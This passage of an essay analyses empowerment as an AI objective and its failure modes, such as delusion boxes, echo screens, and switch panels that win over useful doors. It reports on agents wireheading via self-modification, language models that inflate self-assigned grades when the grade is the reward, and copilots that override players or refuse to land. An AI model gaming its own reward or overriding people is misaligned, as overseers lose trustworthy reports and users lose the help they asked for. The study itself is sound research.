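The remaining argument, and the simplest, is that an AI that maximises people's empowerment would not wirehead anyone, because a person fixed to an electrode affects very little and so has low empowerment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues similarly that a physically restrained person has little power, because most goals are harder to pursue under restraint.

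The argument works for a patient strapped to a bed, or for someone floating in Nozick's tank with no way out. Whatever they try to do, the later state of the world is about the same, so their empowerment is close to zero. However, the straps and the tank cause the low score, and wireheading can happen without either, as it did with Olds's rats, which weren't tied to the pedal.

Imagine a person with an electrode who sits in the hallway with four working doors. They could get up at any moment but never do. They affect very little in practice, but empowerment depends only on what they could do, so they have the same 2 bits as a neighbour without an electrode.

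The result is worse if the outcomes include the state of the person's own brain. With a portable electrode that they can switch on and off, the person can bring about eight outcomes instead of four, because they can be in each room with the current on or off. Their empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. An AI maximising empowerment would have a reason to hand out the electrode and no reason to take it back from someone who never switched it off.

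The empowerment maximiser would not lock the switch in the "on" position, since this would remove four of the eight outcomes. This is an advantage over an AI that maximises pleasure, which would lock the switch if doing so kept pleasure high. The empowerment maximiser would also try to keep the person fit enough to leave, because they could reach fewer rooms if months of sitting wasted their muscles. But its objective would be met equally well whether or not they ever left.

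Someone might reply that the person cannot get up because the craving is too strong. Whether this is inability or unwillingness is a hard question about addiction, which the formula does not resolve. A designer has to specify which actions are available before calculating anything. Cannell discusses a related difficulty: you could type some string of characters now that would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would treat the money as already yours, even though you could never work out what to type. He suggests considering only the states that an agent is likely or able to reach, given a realistic model of its limits.

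The person in the hallway knows how to stand up and has the strength to do it, but is unlikely to. An AI that counted what they were able to do would still give them a full score. If it counted only what they were likely to do, it would give them almost nothing, but it would then be measuring something close to effective empowerment.

Effective empowerment does give a different result. Someone who always stays in the hallway scores zero, so an AI that maximised this quantity would have a reason to keep them away from an electrode that had this effect. But they score zero because their behaviour doesn't vary, not because of the craving or the pleasure. A novelist who goes to the same desk every morning also scores zero if the AI records only which room people are in, so the AI would have the same reason to interrupt their writing. A person who wandered among the four rooms at random, with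 a portable electrode switched on the whole time, would score the full 2 bits.

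## Can control be faked, as pleasure can?

People can easily be wrong about whether they control something, but they can hardly be wrong about whether they are enjoying themselves, even if a brain scanner shows pleasure they don't feel. Suppose an office thermostat has a display that follows the dial but no wire to the boiler. The staff turn the dial, watch the number change and believe they are setting the temperature. Whether their empowerment score includes this imaginary control depends on whether one measures the effects of their actions on the display or in the room.

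### Echoes and mirrors

The original definition of empowerment counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensors. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, wanted a quantity that an organism could in principle work out from its own experience, so they left out effects that only an all-knowing observer would detect. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't perceive its own pushing because it can't sense where the box is. Leaving out such effects makes some sense, because it is hard to use control that you never find out about.

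But then an effect on the sensors counts even if nothing else happens. The staff get credit for the number on the display, even though the room stays cold. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell gives two purer cases, an echo command and a mirror.

An echo command prints back whatever the agent types. If the agent types ten characters, choosing each from 26 letters and a space, it can produce 27¹⁰ different messages and will see whichever one it typed on the screen. Its empowerment is therefore 47.5 bits, which the person in the hallway would need 206 trillion rooms to match. No other use of those ten keystrokes would give the agent higher empowerment, because a channel can't deliver more information than the sender puts in.

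The mirror works in the same way. Suppose a robot's forward-facing camera can't see its arm. If the arm can take 64 positions but touches nothing, it adds zero bits to the robot's empowerment score. A mirror in front of the camera makes all 64 positions visible and raises the arm's contribution to 6 bits, though the arm can reach nothing new. Cannell adds that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality.

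He makes the point about mirrors in a footnote and cites no experiment. The point comes from the definition of empowerment, and the 2008 paper describes a similar real case, although for another purpose. A Sony robot dog lay on a desk and only tilted its head, while an infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front. Its empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits, depending on how finely the researchers divided up the tilts and the readings. The upper figure is slightly higher than the score for four working doors.

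In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues raised the score by redesigning a simulated agent's sensors while leaving its possible moves unchanged. The agent could step in four directions or stay put, and an evolutionary algorithm placed up to 20 detectors around it to maximise its four-step empowerment. Close to a signal source, the best detectors formed a blob that roughly captured the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells away, they formed an arc that captured only the direction.

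This is attractive as a model of how senses adapt to a habitat, but more troubling in an assistant like Salge and Polani's robot, which measures a person's empowerment at the person's senses. Such an assistant could raise the score by giving someone glasses, which would help them, or by surrounding them with screens that respond to every gesture, and the formula has no term that distinguishes the two.

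### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. The world produces an observation *oᵉ*, and the agent receives *o* = *d*(*oᵉ*). The program *d* initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it as part of its action.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show it the highest reward, 1, at every step. It may not be certain that the box exists, so let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), generously assuming that the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds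 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 67 per cent if *r* is 0.5 and 91 per cent if *r* is 0.9.

Ring and Orseau argue, without claiming full proofs, that two other agents would also use the box. An agent that seeks a goal would use it to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs would use it to make them predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, meaning observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, because a box that returns what the agent has programmed can't provide these for long.

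*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes a small working demonstration of a similar failure. An agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses rewards. When a tile that would let it modify itself comes within its six-step planning horizon, the agent abandons the search and goes straight to that tile. Afterwards, everything it perceives gives it the maximum reward, and it stops doing anything useful.

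Ring and Orseau do not discuss empowerment, but their set-up shows what an agent that maximises it would do. Suppose its sensors can register 256 different observations. With the box, it can make itself see any of them, so its empowerment is log₂ 256, or 8 bits, the most that any agent with those sensors could have. The agent only needs access to the box and doesn't have to switch it on, because empowerment measures what the agent could do, whereas reward counts only once it is received.

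A box that is stuck on one observation reduces empowerment to zero, because what the agent observes then carries no information about its actions. A reward maximiser, however, may have no reason to avoid such a box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a kind of self-delusion in which the agent observes the same reward whatever the true reward is. If that reward is the maximum, a reward maximiser can't do better. An AI maximising people's control over what they sense would therefore not fix them on a single blissful scene, as a pleasure maximiser might, but would have reason to give them a headset that shows whatever they ask for.

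### Measuring effects on the world instead

The standard fix is to measure how actions affect the later state of the world rather than the sensors. If the measured state is the office temperature, the staff with the disconnected thermostat score zero. The mirror also no longer raises the robot's score, because the 64 arm positions are 64 states of the world whether or not the robot can see them.

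Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed the same repair for AI objectives in general. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges them to be reasonably happy. A film may show him things that aren't there, but it changes his picture of a make-believe world without changing what he thinks about the dogs.

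An agent built this way has no obvious reason to use a delusion box. When it considers feeding itself false images, its current model predicts that they won't change the world itself. Likewise, an AI that estimated people's empowerment from its model of the world would gain nothing by planning to deceive itself about how much they have. Hibbard supports the claim about delusion boxes with two simple examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. His method also requires the designer to describe what matters, such as particular people, before the agent has learned the model it would use to identify them.

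One difficulty is that sensors and screens are also parts of the world. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the function that distorts the agent's reward depends on the state of the environment. A complete description of the world would therefore include every setting of the delusion box and every message on the echo screen, and the ten characters would still count for 47.5 bits. Cannell replies that immediate sensor inputs affect only a subset of the state, which is true, but a small subset can hold a lot of information.

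A designer can leave the screen out when measuring control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes a similar choice with a matrix, called a sensor, that selects which components of the state the agent is trying to control. But an AI that ignored screens would also ignore the letters people write on them.

The other difficulty is that an AI knows the state of the world only through its model. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes an agent that maximises empowerment as having complete knowledge of how its environment works and observing the state directly. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent without these advantages can only approximate its empowerment, and that a poor model can skew the result. Suppose an AI thinks that all four doors off the hallway are open when two are locked. It calculates the empowerment of the person there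 as 2 bits. The correct figure is 1.58 bits, because the person can only reach two rooms or stay where they are.

Maximising makes such errors worse. Suppose an AI compares 100 plans that would all leave someone equally powerful, and its estimates of that power have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit. Even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone, the plan with the highest estimate will, on average, look about 2.5 bits better than it is.

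Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his repair needs an accurate model, but thinks inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. That is a fair answer where mistakes show up quickly. But a mistake about what a person could do, such as thinking a locked door is unlocked, may never show up, because people try only a few of their options.

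### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting had language models grade themselves in an experiment released in November 2025, which shows what training can do when a system controls its own measurement. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, summarised news articles, judged whether film reviews were positive and did single-digit arithmetic. Africa and Ting trained each model for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples.

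In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them came from whether the grade was used as the reward.

On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by 0.92 with the incentive and 0.55 without it, so the incentive accounts for about 0.37 of the gap. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Without the incentive, the gap was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Inflating grades didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

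Some of the apparent overconfidence in the 0.55 figure may come from comparing two different scales. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. The difference between the conditions is less affected, because they used the same score.

The experiment did not involve empowerment, or any person whose control a model could measure. A closer parallel would be an assistant that rated its user's control from 0 to 1 and received the rating as its reward, because it could also choose a high number. Myers and colleagues' assistants are less exposed because they learn their estimates from what followed a person's actions. They can't assign a high rating at will, though they might still steer towards situations that the estimates overrate. The experiment's models were also small, and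 they could tamper only by writing a higher grade. Africa and Ting note that larger models might avoid tampering or do it more subtly.

### Action sequences nobody could find

Even an AI with a perfect model of the world could credit people with control they lack, because the formula counts every sequence of actions they could physically perform. For example, someone might be locked in a room with a keypad on the door and have one attempt at a six-digit code they don't know. One of the million codes opens the door, so the formula gives them 1 bit for the choice between leaving and staying, even though their chance of getting out is one in a million. Telling them the code would not change their score, so an AI that maximised the score would have no reason to do it.

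Cannell's example of the keystrokes that would unlock a stranger's cryptocurrency poses the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose someone can bring about 1,000 outcomes with their own money and could bring about another million with the stranger's. Counting the keystrokes as available raises that person's empowerment from 10 bits to 19.9.

Klyubin and colleagues (2008) offer a partial solution. They distinguish "objective" empowerment, which takes the exact state of the world as given, from "subjective" empowerment, which uses only what the agent could know from its own history. To someone who doesn't know the code, every code has the same tiny chance of working. Their choice of code therefore carries no information about whether the door will open, and the keypad gives them almost no subjective empowerment. Once an AI tells them the code, the keypad gives them 1 bit. Unlike the objective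 version, the subjective one rewards an AI for giving people information they can use.

Allowing for ignorance of facts doesn't solve the cryptocurrency case, however. A wallet's public key mathematically determines the private key that unlocks the wallet, so someone who can look up the public key already has all the facts and lacks only the computing power to work out the private key. A formula that allows for ignorance of facts but assumes perfect reasoning would still treat the money as theirs.

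Cannell suggests that practical approximations may reduce the problem. A program that tried random keystrokes would almost certainly never type the private key, so its estimate would exclude the money. But it would also never produce a job application, which most people can write. An AI needs a model of the person to know which sequences that person could think of.

Some newer measures of power include such a model. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from a person's ability to attain each of a range of possible goals. Adding a goal that they have no chance of attaining leaves their power unchanged, so the stranger's money no longer counts. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this approach, the robot's model of how the human behaves determines the chance of success. If an AI overestimated someone's patience with forms, it could still count a pension they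 will never manage to claim as part of their power.

### A simulated world under full control

Suppose an AI avoids all these errors and offers someone an experience machine that, unlike Nozick's, responds to what they do. The occupant can build cities and move mountains inside it, and knows how to. If they can put each of 1,000 virtual objects in any of eight places, they have 3,000 bits of empowerment. Measuring empowerment by states of the world doesn't rule out this machine, because the computer is part of the world and its memory really changes.

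One can argue that the control is fake because the things the occupant means to affect aren't there. They may believe they are running a hospital, but no real patient recovers. They also depend on whoever controls the power supply. Measuring empowerment over a long horizon accounts for this dependence only a little. If there is a probability *q* that someone will cut the power and erase everything before the horizon, the occupant's empowerment is multiplied by (1 − *q*). With a 50 per cent chance of losing everything, they still have 1,500 bits.

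Cannell calls video games "empowerment superstimuli". He means this as evidence that people are drawn to empowerment, but the term can also support the sceptic. A superstimulus is an exaggerated trigger for a natural response. For example, a bird will sit on an oversized dummy egg in preference to its own, even though the dummy can't hatch.

The philosopher David Chalmers takes the other side in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer, which can affect one another and the people who use them. On this view, someone who builds a virtual house has built something, though not a house of bricks. Chalmers also thinks virtual reality avoids part of Nozick's objection, because its users choose what to do.

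Ordinary life gives this view some support. A bank balance is largely data, yet we still say that people control their money. A designer who excluded the simulation by ignoring everything inside computers would also exclude bank balances, novels in progress and conversations with friends abroad.

Chalmers answers the claim that the machine contains nothing to control. But an occupant who believes that the patients are made of flesh is still mistaken about what they control. An occupant who knows that the world is virtual, and keeps it separate from the real one as Hibbard does with films, doesn't make this mistake. Their control is what it seems to be, though it may not be worth having.

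The formula assigns these two occupants the same empowerment, because a person's beliefs about what they are controlling don't affect the count. It also gives very little weight to a way out. Suppose the occupant has time either to rearrange the virtual world or to leave and bring about one of 1,000 outcomes outside, but not both. The exit then adds 1,000 outcomes to 2³⁰⁰⁰, which raises their empowerment by far less than a trillionth of a bit. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore gain almost nothing by including an exit.

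## Can a person have a great deal of real control that is worth nothing to them?

Someone who flips a light switch really changes the state of the world, but may have no use for the change. If an AI gave a person a thousand such switches and nothing else, their high empowerment score would be accurate and they would be no better off. The score would be a worthless maximum, as real bliss from an electrode would be if hedonism is false. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an AI maximising empowerment can choose this outcome even when it could have let the person achieve any goal they might have.

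### A hallway with seven switches

Their example amounts to the hallway with four rooms, plus a panel of seven on-off switches. The person has one of four possible goals and achieves it by entering a particular room, where they then stay. The switches make no difference to any of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait.

A robot controls the building but doesn't know which goal the person has. It can make the switches usable, which locks every door, or open the doors, which freezes every switch.

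Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count influence over the whole sequence of states, not only the last one. The example is deterministic, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of different histories the person could produce. With the switches free, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step, because they can flip any one of the seven switches or leave everything as it is. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting, so it doesn't add a ninth. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, so the score is 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, which makes 12 histories. Waiting throughout makes a thirteenth, so the score is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

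A robot that maximises empowerment therefore frees the switches, and the person can't get into any of the rooms. If it had opened the doors instead, they could have walked into the room they wanted.

With *N* goals, *m* switches and *T* steps, the scores are *T* log₂(*m* + 1) for the switches and log₂(*NT* + 1) for the doors. In the table, *N* is always four.

| Switches | Steps | Switches free | Doors open |
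|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4.75 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 7 | 3 | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 1,023 | 3 | 30 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 7 | 10 | 30 bits | 5.36 bits |
| 7 | 100 | 300 bits | 8.65 bits |

Each further step multiplies the number of switch histories by eight, which adds 3 bits. It adds only four door histories, because the person can enter a room only once and the extra step gives them one more moment to do it. Extra switches raise the first score without changing the second. The gap therefore grows without limit as steps or switches are added, and over three steps, two switches already score higher than four goals.

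Some of this growth comes from counting whole histories, whereas the original 2005 formula counts only final states. In three steps, the person can flip up to three of the seven switches, which gives 64 possible arrangements, or 6 bits. With the doors open, the person can end up in five places, or 2.32 bits. The robot still chooses the switches, but seven switches have only 128 arrangements, so raising their score above 7 bits takes more switches, not more steps.

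According to the paper's statement on AI use, Anthropic's language model Claude carried out the derivations, and the human authors take responsibility for them. These counts are short enough to check by hand.

### How contrived is the example?

The robot has to choose between the doors and the switches. If it could free both, and the switches also worked from inside the rooms, the person would have 1,280 possible histories, or 10.32 bits, and the robot would open the doors. An empowerment maximiser is therefore not opposed to people's goals, but it will sacrifice them for slightly more empowerment. If it could add three more switches by locking the doors, it would do so, because ten switches alone score 10.38 bits. Real assistants face choices of this kind whenever time or money is short.

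The rooms also lead nowhere, whereas getting what one wants in real life often opens up further options. This supports Cannell's claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that the best plans for most goals converge on gaining power if one looks far enough ahead. If each room led on to 100 other places, the person could eventually end up in any of 400 places. That is 8.6 bits, compared with 7 bits for seven switches when only final states count. So over a longer horizon, the rooms can offer more empowerment than a small panel. But a panel of 20 switches still offers more than the rooms, with over a million arrangements, and a one-kilobyte computer file is in effect a panel of 8,192 switches.

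Finally, the switches are useless because the example says so. None of the four goals involves them, and a person who liked making patterns with lights would see the panel differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments in which people pursue them. People care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. That is plausible, and it means that most of the differences one could make to the world are differences nobody wants. (Whether having options is good for a person apart from their goals is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

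The theorem shows that empowerment can rank the two buildings in the wrong order, but not how often this happens. In the paper's randomly generated worlds, where every outcome is a possible goal, empowerment and the ability to attain goals tend to rise together. The danger is greatest where an AI can easily create influence that no one needs, as it can with software. For example, a company could give its customers 200 settings for how their account looks but no way to close it.

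### Getting the wrong thing every time

The obvious fix is to count only influence related to the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study one such measure, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. A person who wants to enter a room ignores the switches, so the building with free switches scores zero. The building with open doors scores 2 bits, because the observer sees which of four rooms the person enters.

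Their second result shows that this measure can stay the same even when people stop getting what they want. Suppose a drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee, and a customer is equally likely to want either. The machine delivers the chosen drink 90 per cent of the time and otherwise jams. An observer who sees the drink learns which one the customer wanted, which is 1 bit of information, but learns nothing from a jam, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped, so that the coffee button produces tea and the tea button coffee, nobody ever gets the drink they wanted. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the customer's wish from the drink.

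The same holds for any number of equally likely goals and any rewiring that gives each goal the outcome of another. The information stays the same because the machine produces the same set of outcomes, matched to different goals. The chance of achieving each goal falls to zero if, under the original wiring, people pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident.

The proof assumes that the customer keeps pressing the coffee button. A real customer would work out the swap within a cup or two, start pressing the other button, and lose almost nothing. The result therefore matters most where people can't learn from the mistake because they have only one try, the consequences arrive years later (as they can when choosing a pension), or the wiring keeps changing.

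Empowerment has the same blind spot. If someone shuffles the signs on the four doors, the person in the hallway can still reach four rooms and still has 2 bits. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already noticed this problem with keyboards in *First Contact*. They wanted to design interfaces that turn signals such as eye movements or muscle activity into a machine's actions, without knowing what the user was trying to do. If the keys of a standard keyboard are randomly rearranged, the typist will struggle, but each key still produces exactly one character, so the information that passes from keypress to screen does not change.

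As a remedy, Reddy and colleagues also reward an interface when the situation makes the user's next command easy to predict, on the assumption that a confusing interface makes people's commands more erratic. On its own, this would favour an interface so frustrating that the user always gives the same command, so the reward also requires a wide range of commands overall. They tested the resulting score on 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games. Its rank correlation with success at the task averaged 0.43, and in each of the five domains users performed best with the highest-scoring interface.

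That is good evidence that confusion shows up as noise. It is weaker evidence about interfaces that consistently mislead people, because someone who confidently presses the wrong button every time isn't acting erratically.

### Control that people seek out

The people in these examples get nothing from their situation. They face locked doors or hold the wrong drink, and they would complain if they could, whereas a wirehead is content. The nearest equivalent to a wirehead would be someone who eagerly exercised control that had no further use, and video games offer something like this on a large scale.

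*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 people in the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, water, fire and air and combine two elements at a time, making steam from water and fire, for instance. There are 720 elements to discover, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations yield anything. The game gives no outside reward, and an element is useful only for making further elements.

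The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can lead to, a simpler measure than channel capacity. "Human" leads to 83, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". They then compared the combinations that players tried with random ones that the same players could have tried. Players favoured combinations likely to produce empowering elements, and this preference predicted their choices better than a preference for elements they had seldom used. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements. Success by itself made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after doing well.

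A simpler explanation is that players just wanted their next combination to work, and a model based on that alone also described their behaviour well. To separate the two explanations, Brändle and colleagues compared each successful choice with another that would have succeeded, and each failed choice with another that would have failed. Empowerment still predicted what people chose, though more weakly.

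In a follow-up, 97 people played a smaller version of the game and 98 played the same version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The scrambling left the structure intact, so each element led to exactly as many others as before. Yet the preference for empowering elements disappeared, and people tried an average of 159 combinations instead of 466. Like the rearranged keyboard, the scrambled game has the same formal possibilities and is much less use to a person. People seem to be drawn to options they can make sense of, not to the number of options as such. (Participants in both versions earned money for new elements, so the comparison doesn't isolate play for its own sake.)

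A newer experiment adds less than it first appears to. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) had 26 children and 24 adults play a survival game called Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no score. Players with higher empowerment made more discoveries, such as how to craft a pickaxe. But the researchers calculated each player's empowerment from the actions they had tried, and treated the results of untried actions as unpredictable. Players who explored more would therefore tend to have higher measured empowerment, whatever their reason for exploring.

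### Is an absorbed player like a wirehead?

Cannell describes games as superstimuli for empowerment, which suggests a comparison with wireheading, and the extreme players in Little Alchemy 2 fit it best. Sixteen of them tried more than 10,000 combinations each. But the average was 158, and only about 2 per cent of players went beyond 1,000. Most people had enough fairly soon, like Olds's rat with the electrode in its septal area. The data also doesn't show whether the sixteen were enjoying themselves, because Brändle and colleagues recorded what people did, not how they felt. Brain research on wanting and liking gives reason not to infer feelings from behaviour.

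Ordinary play is also worth something on every main theory of welfare. A hedonist counts the fun, a desire theorist the satisfied wish to find the next element, and an objective-list theorist perhaps a small achievement. None of these depends on how many outcomes the player controls, and studies of players suggest that enjoyment doesn't either. *Leveling up fun* finds that enjoyment depends on learning progress, expectations and success. Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *I’m the leader and I’m going to save the world*, found that players usually liked feeling empowered, but also valued sometimes feeling powerless because this gave the story meaning. Some of the best victories came after long periods of failure.

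Cannell doubts that an AI maximising our empowerment would stop us playing. He argues that most popular kinds of game exploit aspects of empowerment, so fun may not be a waste, especially in moderation. That is reasonable if play is practice for controlling other things, as it often is for children. But the AI would need some way to tell moderation from excess. Counting the outcomes a person can bring about doesn't provide one, because a game with enough movable objects can score higher than almost anything the person might do outside it.

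An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to make anyone play with the switches, because the robot in the hallway gets its 9 bits by freeing them, even if nobody touches them. Effective empowerment, which depends on what the person does, gives a better result at first. Someone who ignores the switches and heads for the room they want has no influence while the doors are locked and 2 bits when they are open, so an assistant maximising effective empowerment would open the doors. But if the same person started playing with the switches, choosing among the eight possibilities at random, they would score the full 9 bits. The assistant would then do best by keeping the doors locked and the person absorbed in the panel, and if the person enjoyed it, they would be hard to tell apart from a wirehead.

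## Would an AI that maximises a person's options let them use any up?

Most things worth doing use up options. Someone who buys a house no longer has the money for a different one, and someone who spends Saturday with a friend can't spend it climbing alone. In the example with the seven switches, the person in the hallway can enter any of the four rooms but must then stay there. An AI that maximises their total empowerment over time therefore has a reason to keep them in the hallway for as long as it can.

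Charlie Steiner raised the hoarding objection in a comment on Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that an AI that only wants a person to be powerful would oppose whatever they want the power for, since doing it might use some up. Byrnes agreed that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Even if Cannell is right that the best plans for most goals converge on gaining power, most of those plans eventually spend it, while a plan for maximising power does not.

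### A copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment in which empowerment otherwise did well. *AvE* used the computer game Lunar Lander, in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very difficult. Du and colleagues trained a copilot, a program that receives the player's command and replaces it if another command looks sufficiently better. The copilot wasn't given the flags' position, but it recorded the player's last 20 commands, which gave some clue to where the player was heading.

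The copilot's reward was

*R* = *R*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ + *c* × *E*,

where the first term is the game's own reward, mainly for landing in the right place, *E* is the player's estimated empowerment, and *c* is the weight on it. Du and colleagues estimated *E* with their scatter proxy, using ten random flights, and tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. They got the best results at 0.001. For a pilot that gave the wrong command 30 per cent of the time, adding the empowerment term raised successful landings from 8.5 to 30.7 per cent. For one that repeated its last command 85 per cent of the time, the term made almost no difference.

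Twenty people then played 50 games with each of two copilots, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that added the empowerment term. They rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

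When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and concentrate on hovering. Du and colleagues acknowledge that too much emphasis on empowerment can prevent landing altogether. A NeurIPS reviewer of *AvE* had asked whether the proxy gave the copilot an incentive to prevent landing, because random flights that start close to the goal more often end in the same place. Another reviewer doubted that the proxy was close enough to empowerment to deserve the name, but an exact measure would have the same effect here, because landing ends the game and leaves the craft with nowhere to go, while a craft in the air can still reach many places.

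The same paper includes a case where a person can reach a goal without losing options. In a grid simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person on all four sides, and an assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment got them to their goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, treating every space as a possible goal, succeeded in only half of the trials. It sometimes put a block on the goal itself, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. When the assistant only had to choose between two possible goals, one of them correct, inference always worked and took 2.6 steps.

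### The weight at which the assistant refuses

A simplified version of the game shows how much weight on empowerment is too much. Landing earns a reward of *r* once and ends the game. The player has 2 bits of empowerment while hovering and none after landing. If the assistant had only one decision to make, it could land and collect *r*, or hover and collect 2*c*, where *c* is the weight on empowerment. It would hover if *c* were greater than *r*/2, which is 50 if *r* is 100.

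A real copilot faces this decision again and again, which lowers the threshold. Let β again be the weight on each step relative to the one before. Landing now is worth *r*, while hovering for one more step and then landing is worth 2*c* + β*r*. The assistant therefore waits if

*c* > (1 − β)*r*/2.

The next step presents the same choice with the same numbers, so an assistant that waits once will wait forever. With *r* at 100, it refuses to land once *c* exceeds 0.5 if β is 0.99, or 0.05 if β is 0.999. A more patient assistant is less willing to land because it discounts a delayed reward less. As β approaches 1, even a tiny weight on empowerment is enough to stop it from landing.

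One might object that an assistant that forbids landing has removed an option, and so has lowered the player's empowerment. That is true, but the loss is small. Suppose landing is one of four outcomes available to the player at each step. Forbidding it leaves three, or 1.58 bits. Allowing it keeps the full 2 bits until the player lands, after which they have none. If the player lands with probability *p* at each step, the totals over time are

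- 2/(1 − β(1 − *p*)) if the assistant allows landing
- 1.58/(1 − β) if it forbids landing.

With β at 0.99 and no separate reward for landing, allowing players to land gives the higher total only if *p* is below about 1 in 380. So an assistant that maximised only empowerment would let players land only if they hardly ever wanted to.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a robot with a different measure of power. If the robot cares about a person's future power and could give them the means to harm themselves, it weighs the power they gain by having those means against the power they might lose by using them. (Before an irreversible act, this robot would ask for confirmation and eventually obey.)

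### A helper in the doorway

An assistant that doesn't look far enough into the future can also obstruct someone who would lose nothing by going ahead. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to maximise the choice of another agent, the leader, without telling the helper what the leader wanted. They measured choice as either the number of states the leader could reach in *n* steps or the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps. In a deterministic world, the entropy measure equals the leader's effective empowerment.

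In one small grid, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a narrow passage and could fetch it without help, but the helper could block the way by standing in the entrance. With a short horizon and a fairly high discount factor of 0.7, the helper moved into the entrance and stayed there. A cell in the passage has few neighbours, so the leader would have had fewer immediate choices inside it, and the discount factor made the helper give weight to the choices the leader would have later. With a longer horizon and the same discount factor, the helper kept out of the way.

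The longest horizon was 12 steps, which in such a small grid is equivalent to looking ahead forever. A leader in the passage has time to walk out again and reach any other cell, so going in removes no options, whereas blocking the entrance puts the cells inside out of reach. This solution works only if the leader can get back out. If a gate locked behind the leader, a helper with a longer horizon would take into account all the cells the leader was about to lose, and would have more reason to block the entrance.

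Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the method from *AvE* at horizons from 1 to 12 steps. In the grid with the passage, it left the leader's path clear only at horizons of 1 and 2. In another grid, where the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader, it succeeded only at horizons from 2 to 5. Only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the method failed because its proxy partly measures the assistant's own empowerment. Their method worked in both grids with a long horizon and the higher discount factor. The results therefore count against this proxy more than against empowerment itself.

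Helpers that maximised a person's choice did well on tasks where having choices and succeeding go together. In a game of tag, they protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained directly on the leader's reward, probably because maximising choice gave them feedback at every step and not only when a pursuer caught the leader. In another test, such a helper shared out three kinds of resource between two consumers who each wanted only two of them. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 8 per cent of the time, the same as with a helper trained on their actual preferences, compared with 34 per cent when the resources were shared out at random.

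### Spending and committing
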